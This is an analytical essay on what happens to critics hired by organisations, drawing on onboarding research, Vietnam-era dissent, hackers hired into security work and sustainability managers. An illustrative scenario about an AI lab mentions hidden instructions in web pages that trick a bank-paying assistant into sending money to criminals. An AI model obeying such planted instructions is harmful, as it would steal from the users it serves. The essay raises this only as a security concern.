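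It would be unwise to rely on these particular figures, although nobody has shown them to be false. Without them, the paper lacks its main evidence about why affirmation reduced turnover and its only evidence that the effect occurs outside one company. Even if the data were sound, agreeing to type for another hour for $15 would be a poor measure of whether someone would stay in a job.

There is less reason to doubt the field data. Both coauthors say that Gino was not involved in collecting them, and Staats led that part of the work. Cable wrote in November 2023 that they have the data and have replicated the results, meaning that they got the published results again from the same data, not that they repeated the experiment with new agents. A confidentiality agreement with the company prevents them from sharing the data, so outside researchers cannot check the results. It seems reasonable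 to treat the turnover finding as a promising result from one field experiment and the explanation for it as untested.

### Affirming skills and affirming opposition

The Wipro agents did not bring their whole selves to that first hour, which limits how much encouragement a company that wants to hire its critics can take from the finding that affirmed people stay. Cable and colleagues define a person's best self by the qualities she shows when she is at her best, and acknowledge that her true self may include other things. The last written question, about repeating the behavior in this job, also steered agents toward qualities that Wipro could use. If an agent's proudest memory had been organizing a strike at her previous call center, it would have been a good answer to the question about what she was born to do, but she would probably have picked another story to tell on her first day.

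The experiment therefore affirmed strengths that were useful to the employer. It did not test what happens when an employer affirms a newcomer's opposition to the company. The researchers had no reason to test this, because people who oppose a call center rarely take jobs there. They also measured outcomes the company wanted. They left role innovation, new ideas and speaking up in meetings to future research, although they expected people encouraged to use their own perspectives to be more creative.

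Even turnover, the main measure of success, means something different for critics. Wipro had good reason to count every departure as a loss, but a critic who resigns in protest after the company ignores her warning may be doing what people trusted her to do. Another who stays for ten years may have stopped raising concerns. Lower turnover among hired critics would reduce the company's recruitment costs, but it would not show that they were still acting as critics.

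Cable and colleagues also suggest that affirming the person and promoting the organization should differ less in their effects when the newcomer already fits the organization well. This is plausible, and it implies that the difference matters most for people who fit badly. A critic's values may conflict with the company's on the issue that made her well known, in which case the company cannot affirm everything about her and still expect her to agree with its plans.

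A company can affirm a critic's skills by using what she knows to improve work it already intends to do. To affirm her opposition, it has to accept that she may say it shouldn't do that work at all, and make such judgments part of her job, though it doesn't have to agree with them.

For example, suppose a lab sells an assistant that can log in to people's bank accounts to pay their bills. A security researcher has published several articles on how criminals could hide instructions in a web page to trick the assistant into sending them money. She ends each article by saying the lab should withdraw the product until it can prevent this. The lab hires her to lead its threat analysis.

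Her manager introduces her to the team by going through her best-known article, gives her four engineers and asks for a list of every attack she can think of. She finds twelve, and the engineers can block nine. In her first report, she explains why they can't block the other three and ends by recommending that the product be withdrawn. The executives praise the analysis, pay for the nine fixes and ask for a new report every month. Nobody responds to the recommendation. The template for the next report has columns for the severity of each attack and ways to reduce the risk, but no space to recommend withdrawing the product.

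This is real investiture of her skills. She has more resources than she had outside, people listen to her, and customers are safer from nine kinds of theft. She can still believe that the lab should withdraw the product, but the lab has given her no way to act on that belief as part of her work. By the standards of the Wipro experiment, her onboarding could still be a complete success, because she stays and the executives who read her reports, who are in effect her customers, are satisfied.

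The lab could also affirm her opposition by having whoever can withdraw the product answer her recommendation in writing, with reasons. Her manager could credit her for a well-argued case even when the executives reject it, and she could make it again the next month if the three attacks were still possible. This would be riskier for the lab than praising her, because a written refusal might look very bad if one of the attacks later succeeded.

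The executives might fairly reply that they hired her to find attacks, and that weighing them against the product's usefulness is somebody else's job. Plenty of analysts work on those terms, and she could be wrong about withdrawal, especially if the three remaining attacks are difficult and rare. But if those are her terms, the lab has hired an analyst, and it would be misleading to tell the public that it has brought in a critic to challenge it.

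Keeping her analysis while dropping her conclusion may also be harder than the executives think. When she worked outside the lab, she was trying to find out whether the product was safe enough to sell, so an attack nobody could block was her most important finding. If the lab rewards her for finding problems its engineers can fix, she has less reason to keep looking for the ones they can't.

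## Whether affirmed newcomers conform or innovate

The security researcher whose manager praised her best-known article might feel secure enough to recommend every month that the executives withdraw the product, even if they dislike the advice. Or she might grow fond of the people who gave her four engineers, and drop the recommendation because they have already heard it and she doesn't want to be tiresome.

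Organizational researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether affirmed newcomers change how their jobs are done or do them as their predecessors did. Van Maanen and Schein expected them to innovate, while Gareth Jones, whose 1986 questionnaire Cable and colleagues criticized, expected them to conform.

### Where the theories part

Jones sorted the tactics into two packages. In the "institutionalized" package, newcomers learn as a group, in separate training, through known stages on a known timetable, with an experienced insider to guide them, and the organization affirms who they are. Jones expected this package to produce custodial newcomers and its opposite, the "individualized" package, to produce innovators. The table draws on Epstein's summary of Van Maanen and Schein. It compares the practices that each theory links to innovation with what she found at LINC, the computer firm's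 engineering group.

| What the organization decides | Van Maanen and Schein | Jones | LINC's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach newcomers together or singly | Singly, if their teachers are innovative | Singly | Singly |
| Train them separately or on the job | On the job, if their teachers are innovative | On the job | On the job |
| Set out the career stages or not | Not | Not | Not |
| Set a timetable for promotion or not | Set one | Not | Not |
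| Provide role models or not | Not | Not | Mostly not |
| Affirm or change their identity | Affirm | Change | Affirm |

The theories differ only about timetables and identity. On identity, both sides can accept that starting a job is stressful and that newcomers look for relief, but they disagree about what newcomers do when the organization adds to the stress. In Epstein's account of the original theory, divestiture causes so much anxiety that newcomers conform to reduce it. Jones saw divestiture largely as a lack of support and proposed that it leads newcomers to question their surroundings. For example, a new nurse whom the rest of the ward ignores might copy its routines exactly to stay out of trouble, or she might decide that the ward is badly run.

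Van Maanen and Schein also disagree with Jones about what newcomers do when they feel welcome. Van Maanen and Schein think affirmation removes a constraint, so newcomers keep their own ways of working and try out their own ideas. Jones thinks newcomers with plenty of support have little reason to doubt what their colleagues tell them about the job.

Epstein's account of anxiety leaves room for both views. She borrows from research on scientists and engineers the idea that people are most creative when they feel fairly secure but face some uncertainty. Too much anxiety makes them conform or rebel, and without any they also fail to innovate. If so, affirmation would encourage innovation when it makes a newcomer secure but leaves her with hard problems, and conformity when it leaves nothing to bother her. This is an attractive way to reconcile the theories, but Epstein did not measure anyone's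 anxiety.

Her scale places rebellion at the same end as conformity, because she thinks someone busy fighting the organization has no room left to create anything. A critic who rejects the company's whole purpose therefore scores as no more innovative than an employee who agrees with everything. If affirmation led that critic to accept the purpose and improve the methods, the critic's innovation score would rise, even though the company had lost its most serious internal opponent.

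### What LINC can settle

Epstein reasoned that if the theory was right, an innovative organization should use the tactics that encourage innovation. She had grounds for calling LINC innovative from a company document and an outside observer's assessment, and she used her interviews with supervisors to find out which tactics it practiced. LINC matched six of her seven predictions, including investiture. (Epstein's extra pair, on early failure, isn't in Jones's scheme.)

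Van Maanen and Schein's prediction about promotion timetables failed. They expected an innovative firm to tell people when promotion would come, because those who don't know grow anxious and conform, but LINC had no timetables. Epstein attributed this to LINC's growth of more than 20% a year, which made schedules impractical and meant that the uncertainty affected everyone. But three years later, Jones also linked the absence of a timetable to innovation. LINC fits each theory on five of the six rows in the table, supporting Van Maanen and Schein on identity and Jones on timetables.

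The support is weak even on identity. Epstein never measured whether particular newcomers innovated more after LINC affirmed them, and the firm picked creative people in the first place, so it is hard to know how much the affirmation added to their innovation.

Supervisors described giving newcomers time to settle in, and one said that newcomers started on smaller projects, away from the critical path. This is considerate treatment for an engineer, but a critic might reasonably be more suspicious of it, since a lab could affirm everything about her during a comfortable first year while giving her no say in any important decision.

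### Six tactics in one score

Jones tested his scheme on MBA graduates starting new jobs and found that institutionalized tactics were associated with custodial orientations and individualized tactics with innovation. In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks (1996) later surveyed business school graduates four months into new jobs and again at ten months. They also refined the existing measures of investiture and role innovation.

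Graduates who reported more institutionalized onboarding also reported less role innovation, both attempted and actual. They were more satisfied, were more committed to the organization and identified with it more. They also had less stress and less intention of quitting. Those with more individualized onboarding rated their own performance higher.

The newcomers were happier and more loyal but innovated less, which fits the worry about hired critics. But these results are for the whole package, so they don't show whether investiture itself lowered innovation, raised it or made no difference.

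A combined score can hide how one tactic differs from the rest. Suppose the six tactics are uncorrelated with one another and count equally. Investiture has a correlation of +0.2 with innovation, and the other five each have a correlation of −0.2. The combined score would have a correlation of about −0.33 with innovation, so a reader could easily conclude that affirming people makes them conform, even though investiture is associated with more innovation in this example.

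In *From Outsiders to Insiders*, a dissertation on how onboarding affects newcomers' sense of inclusion, Kuang (2023) cites a 1990 study in which investiture was not highly correlated with the other tactics, and a 1997 study that found no consistent correlation between investiture and the other institutionalized tactics. If investiture often varies independently of the other tactics, results for institutionalized tactics as a group are poor evidence about investiture.

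Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are of limited help here. *Organizational Socialization*, a summary by QIC-WD, a US center on the child welfare workforce, draws on two from 2007, including *Socialization tactics and newcomer adjustment* (Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina, 2007). It reports that onboarding tactics in general have moderate associations with satisfaction, commitment, perceived fit and intentions to quit, and modest ones with performance and turnover. None of these outcomes shows whether a contented newcomer conforms or innovates.

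The more recent *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (2025) covers 183 studies and examines outcomes such as social acceptance, role clarity, commitment and well-being. Its main model does not include role innovation. This is understandable, since employers mostly want to know whether new staff will settle in and stay, but it means that much research on newcomers reveals little about whether they conform.

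### What the questionnaire asks

Combining the tactics would matter less if the investiture items were good, because researchers could analyze them separately. Jones's scale has five, each a statement that newcomers rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One is that the organization has made them feel that their skills and abilities are very important. Two more are that colleagues have been personally supportive and that colleagues have gone out of their way to help. Agreement with the other two counts against investiture: that newcomers have had to change their attitudes and values to gain acceptance, and that experienced members have kept them at a distance until they conformed.

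Only the question about attitudes and values is directly about whether the newcomer has had to change what she believes. A campaigner might join a company where her colleagues praise her skills, help her constantly and never keep her at a distance, but make it clear that she has to stop thinking of the company as an opponent. She would give the most favorable answer to four questions and the least favorable to the one about values. After the researcher reverses the scores for the two negative questions, her average would be 5.8 out of 7, which looks like strong investiture.

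The columnist whose cold editor prints every word of her attacks on the newspaper's advertisers strongly agrees that the newspaper values her skills and strongly disagrees that she has had to change her values. But she gives her colleagues a 2 for support and a 1 for help, and answers the question about distance with a 4, since they are distant with everybody. Her average is 4.2. The campaigner's onboarding scores as much more affirming, although only the campaigner had to give something up.

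In studies that use this scale, a link between investiture and conformity could mean that confirming newcomers' identities makes them conform. It could equally mean that newcomers tend to adopt the views of friendly colleagues, which would be unsurprising and consistent with Van Maanen and Schein's theory. Jones may disagree with Van Maanen and Schein more about what counts as investiture than about how people behave.

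Friendly pressure of this kind does occur. Kuang describes a 2008 study of two New Zealand banks that held Western-style social events, such as mini-golf, which reflected their competitive culture. Some Asian employees felt encouraged to present themselves as Westernized. Others kept their distance and resisted replacing their own values with the bank's. A newcomer who enjoyed the events could well have described her colleagues, accurately, as supportive.

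### Measuring affirmation and new values separately

Kuang's remedy is to treat investiture and divestiture as two tactics that an organization can use together. She wrote 14 questions for each and tried them on 280 full-time workers recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. All worked in a group and had been with their employers for about a year or less. She then cut the 28 questions to 16.

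Kuang found evidence that investiture and divestiture are separate factors rather than opposite ends of one scale. If they were opposites, people who scored high on one would score low on the other, and a statistical model with a single underlying factor would fit the answers well. That model scored only 0.65 on an index where values above 0.95 indicate a good fit, while a model with two factors scored 0.98. Kuang had used the same people to find the two factors and to confirm them, which tends to make a model look better than it is, but in a second sample the two-factor model still fit much better than the one-factor model, at 0.95 against 0.70.

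Kuang also gave the first sample Jones's five questions. Scores on those questions had a correlation of 0.62 with her investiture scale but only 0.11 with her divestiture scale, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. She takes this as support for her view that the older questionnaire mostly measures investiture and misses divestiture.

But Kuang had also changed what divestiture means. In her definition, it "imbues newcomers with attitudes and values that match those of the organization", and a typical question on her scale is whether the organization reinforces its values and norms to newcomers. An organization can do this without denying or removing any part of a newcomer's identity. By her definition, the hour that Wipro's call center spent on pride in the company would be divestiture, although the agents lost nothing by it. A lab that made a columnist give up her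 column without mentioning its values might hardly register. Kuang shows that employers can affirm people and teach them company values at the same time, but her scale was not built to test whether they can affirm people while stripping part of their identity away.

Her second study tested the effects of the two tactics by surveying new workers twice, one week apart. The 217 people who completed both surveys had been in their jobs for about seven months on average. The first survey covered onboarding and inclusion, meaning the sense of belonging to a group that also values one's differences. The second covered job satisfaction and how attached people felt to the job.

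Kuang expected the two tactics to work best together, on the theory that people want both to belong and to be distinctive. She thought newcomers praised only for being different might end up as valued outsiders. But only investiture predicted inclusion, which in turn predicted satisfaction and attachment.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the investiture and inclusion scales overlap. One measures whether respondents think the organization's attitude is "We like you as you are", and the other whether they think it treats them as valued members, so someone who is happy at work may simply agree with both. When Kuang tested whether the scales measured different things, the two-factor model fitted only somewhat better than the one-factor model (0.87 against 0.81), and neither reached the usual standard.

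One of the inclusion questions, whether people can share a view on work issues that differs from their colleagues', comes close to measuring dissent. It would be encouraging if affirmed newcomers agreed with it more often, but people can feel free to disagree without doing so. The security researcher, for example, would probably choose "strongly agree" in the month she stopped recommending withdrawal.

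Kuang describes two other studies that bear more directly on self-expression. In one from 2021, Dufour and colleagues surveyed 325 pairs of supervisors and newcomers three times. When supervisors supported newcomers' creativity, the newcomers performed better, fitted in better socially and were more satisfied. In interviews, supervisors said that this support helped newcomers refine and express their own ideas.

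In a 2019 study, Montani and colleagues found that newcomers who experienced more intense divestiture adjusted less well and expressed themselves less. This is some evidence against Jones's idea that harsh treatment makes people question things, or at least suggests that they may not voice their questions. A lab that treats its critics coldly will probably not hear more criticism from them while they work there, though they may criticize it a lot after they leave.

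### Gratitude and security

The most plausible view is that affirmation encourages a critic to raise some objections and discourages her from raising others. Feeling secure should make her more willing to raise any concern, because she has less to fear. But she owes gratitude to particular people, so it should mostly discourage objections that would hurt them.

Suppose a lab hires a journalist who has written about its careless handling of private data. The head of the product team argued for hiring her over others' objections and has defended her ever since. In her first year she criticizes the research team's data collection, the sales team's contracts and a plan by the legal department. The head of product often cites her outspokenness as proof that the lab welcomes criticism. But she has not objected to anything the product team has done, even though most of her old articles were about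 its products.

She may have good reasons. Perhaps the product team has improved, and perhaps she has privately helped it to. Comparing the subjects of her objections with those of her articles, and checking who stood to lose from each, would be more useful than counting her objections or asking in a questionnaire whether she feels free to speak, since both of those methods would miss the pattern.

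Such a comparison is hard to make with graduates in their first jobs, the group studied by Jones and by Ashforth and Saks. Most of them have no published record of what they thought of the employer before they joined, so a researcher cannot tell which opinions they have stopped expressing. They also need the job more than established critics do and have less idea of how else it could work. Jones found that institutionalized tactics had a stronger custodial effect on newcomers who doubted their own abilities, which might mean that a confident, well-known critic would resist these tactics better. However, confidence in one's abilities does little to prevent conformity that comes from liking one's colleagues.

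Kuang's samples are broader, with an average age in the early thirties, but she did not select people who had opposed their employers, and she would have found few. Settling the question would require perhaps a few dozen critics with published views, some welcomed much more warmly than others for reasons unrelated to how critical they were. Labs are unlikely to provide such a group, since they presumably give the warmest welcome to the critics they already find easiest to like.

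## What can happen to a critic's identity after hiring

Two critics who have stopped objecting would get the same score for conformity, even if one changed her mind after seeing the company's test results and the other still holds her old view but has decided to say nothing until her shares vest. Anyone who wants to know what a job did to a critic has to tell such cases apart. Most cases fit one of five outcomes.

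| Outcome | What happens | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Kept identity | She still judges the company, and people know her for it | Objections to decisions the company cares about, including some that cost her something |
| Withdrawn voice | She keeps her views but stops stating them publicly | Silence on her old subjects, with the old views turning up in private or after she leaves |
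| Assigned dissent | Disagreeing becomes part of her job, so colleagues expect it and can discount it | Regular invitations to object, and decisions that go ahead without an answer |
| Recasting | The company uses her knowledge and reputation while her readiness or standing to oppose it fades | Much work on problems the company wants solved, and no more of the demands it would refuse |
| Persuasion | Evidence changes her mind | She names the claim she has dropped and the evidence against it |

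The outcomes can overlap, and a critic can move from one to another. She might go quiet about one subject while arguing hard about another.

### Keeping quiet

A confidentiality clause can keep a critic from speaking publicly without requiring her to pretend she agrees. Most of the research concerns people who go further and act as if they agree. Patricia Hewlin, who studies organizational behavior at McGill University, named this behavior "facades of conformity" in *And the award for best actor goes to* (2003). She defines these facades as false representations that employees create to seem to embrace the organization's values. Perrigino and Jenkins (2022), in *Antecedents of facades of conformity*, explain that a facade can consist of statements, gestures or displays of emotion, and can include holding back a dissenting view.

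Hewlin then surveyed 238 employees in several industries for *Wearing the cloak* (2009). Facades were related to being in a minority, to seeing the workplace as giving people little say, and to self-monitoring, the habit of watching how one comes across. People who kept up facades tended to be more emotionally exhausted, and exhausted people were more inclined to leave. The survey can't establish whether the facades or the exhaustion came first, since tired people may have less energy for arguing.

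Hewlin, Dumas and Burnett (2017), in *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, proposed that a fair and trustworthy boss makes facades more common, and found support for this. Haldane, in *When a Good Boss is Bad for Workers*, describes their experiment. Undergraduates gave their opinions of a fictional university policy anonymously. The researchers then leaked gossip in a chatroom that the person leading the survey had or lacked integrity. The students then discussed the policy, and the researchers compared their comments with their earlier answers. Students who disagreed with the prevailing view hid their disagreement more when they thought the leader was principled. A survey of full-time employees had similar results, and in both studies the leader's perceived integrity made little difference to people who already agreed.

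Hewlin's explanation is that people speak freely in front of a boss they look down on, but don't want to make trouble for one they respect. If this carries over to companies that hire critics, a critic who joins because she trusts the chief executive may hide more of her views than one who joins for the money. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the students had no jobs at stake and knew the leader only through gossip.

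Perrigino and Jenkins's findings seem more encouraging. They surveyed 2,122 people at an American hospital and found fewer facades among those who believed the organization valued diversity. But they measured that belief with only two questions, one about commitment to a diverse workforce and one about valuing employees from different backgrounds. A hospital's leaders could recruit from every background and still dislike being told they are wrong. Hewlin advises leaders to say outright that they need to hear different views, because employees will defer to a respected boss who says nothing.

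An outsider can hardly detect a good facade because it looks like agreement. The best evidence usually comes after the critic has left, when she says what she thought at the time. But if the company has become unpopular, she has good reason to remember disagreeing all along. A message she sent to a friend on the day of the decision would be better evidence than her later account.

### Dissent on the agenda

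James Thomson worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966 and came to doubt the war in Vietnam. After returning to university teaching, he asked in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) what had happened to the doubters in government. He wrote that senior officials shut out many of the experts, and that other doubters stayed involved but lost influence through what he called "the domestication of dissenters". The dissenter wanted to remain on the inside and his colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so it suited both for the dissenter to feel welcome. Thomson admits that he felt a sense of dignity when his White House boss called him his "favorite dove".

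Thomson's main example is George Ball, the under secretary of state. Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to make his case from time to time, but the escalation continued. Thomson supposed that this let Ball feel he had fought for the right side and let the others feel they had given the case for peace a full hearing. A later doubter, the presidential aide Bill Moyers, got similar treatment. President Johnson reportedly greeted his arrival at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

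Ball rejected this picture of himself in a 1971 interview, the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Under Secretary George Ball*. In the autumn of 1964 he got up at three or four in the morning to dictate a memorandum of about 75 pages, because he couldn't use his office or staff for it. It challenged every assumption of the Vietnam policy. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, regarded putting such things on paper as next to treason. Johnson read the memorandum early in 1965, and Ball then wrote to him every few weeks, each time to oppose a particular proposal to escalate. Johnson knew these papers well enough to argue with them page by page. Two or three times he sided with Ball at the end of a meeting, but the government took the step anyway a couple of weeks later.

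Ball thought Johnson called him a devil's advocate deliberately. A newspaper columnist had learned of the memorandum, and Ball believed the White House then spread the word that he was only arguing the other side as a matter of routine. This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile than Ball's denial suggests, because his dissent could be entirely sincere even if everyone who heard it described that way thought it had been assigned.

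Ball and Thomson also nearly agree about what Ball achieved. Ball thought he had slowed the escalation, and Thomson allows that things might have gone wrong faster without him. But being heard also kept Ball in his job. He said he would probably have quit if Johnson had excluded him from meetings, and that he felt he ought to stay because he always got to make his case. If he had quit, Johnson might have had a prominent public opponent by the summer of 1965.

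While he stayed, Ball worked for the policy as well as against it. In August 1964 he spent a good deal of time with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, trying to win passage of the Tonkin Gulf resolution, which gave Johnson broad authority to use force. Ball already had doubts about the war but thought the resolution would tidy up the president's legal position. According to Thomson, the White House often used doubters to deal with the public because they seemed best able to soothe other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on tasks such as drafting replies to prominent critics and meeting delegations of angry Quakers and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

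Thomson also describes an "effectiveness" trap. An official who objects too often loses influence, so he gives way on today's issue to keep his influence for a later one. This can be sensible, but the same reasoning applies to the later issue, and he can follow it for a whole career without ever using the influence he has kept.

### Does the label matter?

Ball's colleagues knew that he meant what he said, so calling him a devil's advocate arguably did no harm. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments in which she tested a very similar idea by comparing sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate.

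For the first, Nemeth and her students seated people in groups of four at a table with partitions between them and had them communicate by computer. The groups had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Every participant favored less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the other three members were scripted. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third agreed too, argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion, or made the same argument because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

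Afterward, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the position they already held, so the exercise seems to have helped them persuade themselves that they had been right.

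In that experiment, participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew privately agreed with the majority, one who they knew believed the position she was arguing, and one whose beliefs they did not know. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed identical comments in every condition. Each participant then proposed as many solutions as possible, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality.

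Only sincere dissent led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ from one another on any measure. The advocate most like the sincere dissenter was the one whom everyone knew to believe her position. She held the same view and used the same words, and differed only in having been asked to argue. Nemeth suggests that people think differently about a speaker who has been given a role, partly because there is no point in trying to change her mind.

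If this applied to the White House, Johnson's label would have weakened Ball's influence even on colleagues who knew how strongly he felt. That is a large extrapolation from experiments in which groups of strangers typed to one another for a single session, since Ball's colleagues had worked with him for years and could see his face. The experiments also measured how widely people thought, which is only one part of making a good decision and is little evidence of whether a group would reverse one. Still, they are a reason for a company to be careful about giving a critic the title of internal challenger, because the title could make her easier to ignore.

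An organization can seek real opposition without hiring a critic. The Catholic Church abolished the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983, and when it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church listened and decided his argument was irrelevant. Hitchens remained as much a critic as before, but five years on the Church's staff might have changed that.

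Someone with the minutes of a company's meetings could look for assigned dissent by checking what happens after the critic speaks. Her objection has some effect if the next speaker answers her or the proposal comes back changed, but probably not if the chair just thanks her and moves on, month after month.

### Hackers who joined the industry

Under assigned dissent, the critic still opposes the company, at least in form. Recasting is harder to notice, because her knowledge becomes more useful to the company as her opposition fades. The best-documented example outside AI may be the hackers of the 1990s. *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's 2022 history based on dozens of interviews, traces how members of the hacker underground became employable security experts.

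Goerzen and Coleman's abridged *From subversives to CEOs* describes the campaign against Microsoft. Hackers and other researchers published flaws in its products on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993 whose users mostly believed that exposing flaws was the way to get them fixed. By the hackers' account, Microsoft stonewalled. In March 1997 a programmer released a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and the company denied that this was a security flaw. That summer it invited three of its loudest critics to dinner in Las Vegas. Yobie Benjamin thought the dinner was a good first effort. Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, of the Boston hacking group L0pht, said he had wanted to walk out after about seven minutes.

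The attacks became more spectacular over the next few years, and Microsoft's reputation suffered. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft was hiring from the hacker scene. A member of L0pht summed up the new policy as "If you can't beat them, hire them". One recruit, Window Snyder, started a conference called BlueHat that brought hackers into the company.

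Security gained a great deal from this. In *Anti Security*, Coleman and Goerzen credit hackers with shaming companies into patching their software, helping to write the rules for disclosing flaws, and developing bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Many of the hackers had wanted these things. If a critic demands that a company fix its bugs and the company hires her to fix them, her opposition may fade because she got what she demanded, and it would be wrong to count that as a loss.

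The loss is clearer where critics made demands that companies didn't want to meet. L0pht had joined @stake, a security consultancy, around the turn of the century. In September 2003, @stake's chief technology officer, Dan Geer, and six other security experts published a paper about the danger of having one dominant operating system, which makes it easier for worms and viruses to spread. Microsoft was one of @stake's largest clients, according to the USENIX magazine ;login: (2003). Fisher (2003) reported in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* that @stake announced Geer's dismissal the day after the paper appeared.

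In *@Stake pulls pin on Geer*, posted on Bugtraq, Kobly (2003) set the company's explanation, that the paper's values and opinions were not in line with its own, beside a statement on its research page about taking things apart and sharing what it learned with the world. The firm's defenders could reply that a corporate officer shouldn't attack a client in public, and most consultancies would agree. But the case shows the limit of the criticism the firm would accept. A consultancy can charge a client for help in closing a hole it finds in the client's program, but it has nothing to sell a client whose fault is being too dominant.

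Geer was a scientist with more than thirty years in security, and he didn't come round to his employer's view. But he lost the standing to say such things from inside the industry. Other people at @stake could draw their own conclusions about which subjects were safe, and an observer would never learn about the papers they decided not to write.

According to Goerzen and Coleman, the experts' professional success did not settle the argument over whose security they were protecting and from what. A flaw that lets thieves into a company's servers and a product designed to collect its users' data can both expose people, but a security department usually has a budget only for fixing the flaw. Their history relies a good deal on people who benefited from the change. Hackers who refused security jobs or could not get them might have described the same years as a defeat.

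### Environmental staff and the word "hippies"

Companies and universities have also created jobs for people who care about causes whose advocates once worked mainly outside these institutions. For *Hippies on the Third Floor*, Christopher Wright, Daniel Nyberg and David Grant (2012) interviewed sustainability managers and consultants in Australia about how they saw themselves. They found three identities, which they call the green change agent, the rational manager and the committed activist. The same person could use more than one, depending on the audience. A manager might present an emissions cut to the finance department purely as a saving, and talk with friends that evening about the planet's future.

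Grace Augustine's *We're Not Like Those Crazy Hippies* (2021) studies sustainability managers at American universities, whose jobs activists had helped create. To secure their position, the managers distanced themselves from activists and presented their work as neutral and technical. Over time, the work moved away from what the movement had wanted, which Augustine calls jurisdictional drift.

Wright and colleagues could be describing people who keep their identity but change their vocabulary, while Augustine describes an occupation that loses its original purpose. Both can happen in the same office. A manager may still see herself as a committed activist, and even go on marches, while her job turns into measuring each building's electricity use. Interviews about how people see themselves would miss this change because it is in what they do all day. Asking a hired critic whether she still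 holds her old views would also miss a change in her work.

Neither study is directly about hired critics. Few of these managers had become known for attacking their employers, so they had less of a public role to lose. But nobody had to silence them. Those in Augustine's study drifted because they wanted their programs to survive and had noticed which arguments worked.

### How a manner becomes an identity

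People who use an argument only because it works can come to believe it through repetition. In *Provisional Selves*, Ibarra (1999) studied junior consultants and investment bankers who were moving from analysis and project work to advising clients. They had to look like trusted advisers long before they felt like advisers. Ibarra found that they did this by trying out "provisional selves", temporary ways of behaving that bridged the gap between who they were and what the new role seemed to require.

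In this process, people watch role models to see what sort of person succeeds, try out some of what they see, and judge the result by their own standards and by how others react. They keep what passes and drop or adjust the rest. Ibarra opens with the writer Michael Lewis, who learned to sell bonds at Salomon Brothers by copying the two best salesmen he knew. He compared it to learning a foreign language, where one day you catch yourself thinking in the language and eventually you dream in it.

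Suppose a campaigner who has spent years accusing a soft drinks company of harming children takes a job there. She notices that the nutritionists whom executives listen to say "consumer concern" and never "harm". When she tries the phrase in a meeting, the executives agree to reduce the sugar in a drink, which they had refused to do the year before. The experiment succeeds with the executives and also by her own standards, because children will consume less sugar, so she uses the phrase again. Two years later she is using it even in her private notes.

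She had a good reason for every step, so she didn't notice how much she was changing. She was supposed to check herself against her own standards, but she approved each small trial separately and never had to approve the whole change. Her other check was how listeners reacted, and they were all insiders. A former colleague who heard her say "consumer concern" at dinner would probably have laughed, which might have helped her notice the change.

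A provisional self can look just like one of Hewlin's facades, since in both cases someone acts a part that she hasn't made her own. But someone keeping up a facade knows that she disagrees and finds the pretense tiring, while someone trying out a provisional self is finding out whether the part suits her. A facade might turn into a provisional self over time, because a person exhausted by pretending can stop either by leaving the company or by starting to believe what she says. This is conjecture, as neither Hewlin nor Ibarra followed hired critics.

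Established critics will probably change less than Ibarra's bankers. The bankers wanted the new role, and Ibarra notes that professional identity is more changeable early in a career. Some of them also resisted copying their seniors because it felt false, and kept the style that had worked in their previous jobs. A critic of fifty has had decades of success with her own style, but she may keep it only until she has learned the new work, as the radiology residents did with their older identity.

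### Changing one's mind

To the campaigner, the change probably felt like learning, and some critics do learn that they were wrong. Ball's interview describes a fairly clear case of persuasion, though in the opposite direction. Around the beginning of 1965, Ball gave Bill Moyers the long memorandum on Vietnam over lunch. Moyers read it and, according to Ball, called it the beginning of his conversion. He passed it to the president and later became the doubter whom Johnson teased about the bombing.

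This is a good candidate because Moyers could point to a particular document that changed his mind, and the change took him away from the position his job rewarded. However, the story comes from the memorandum's author, who had good reason to like it.

A hired critic who comes to agree with her employer lacks the second feature, because her new opinion is also the convenient one. She may still be right, but she needs to show more. Suppose she had accused a messaging company of keeping messages after users deleted them. After she is hired, an engineer shows her how deletion works, and an outside auditor confirms it. She publicly withdraws the accusation and explains why, but continues to say that the company collects too much data about who talks to whom. She seems to have been persuaded, because she gave up only the claim that the evidence addressed. If she had dropped all her complaints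 in the same month, the evidence about deletion could explain only one of those changes.

### Staying a critic

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully's *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995) is the best-known account of people who are committed both to their organization and to a cause or community at odds with its dominant culture. Meyerson and Scully call them tempered radicals. A typical example is a feminist who values her career in a male-dominated company. Tempered radicals keep both commitments despite the conflict. They pursue small wins, learn to speak the language of both sides and maintain ties with people outside the organization who share their cause.

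Meyerson and Scully warn that each side may think the tempered radical a hypocrite, and that she can end up lonely in both. She is also under pressure to put off her radical aims until she has more power, by which time she may no longer hold them. This resembles Thomson's effectiveness trap. Her ties to outsiders are the main protection against it, since people outside have no reason to wait for her promotion.

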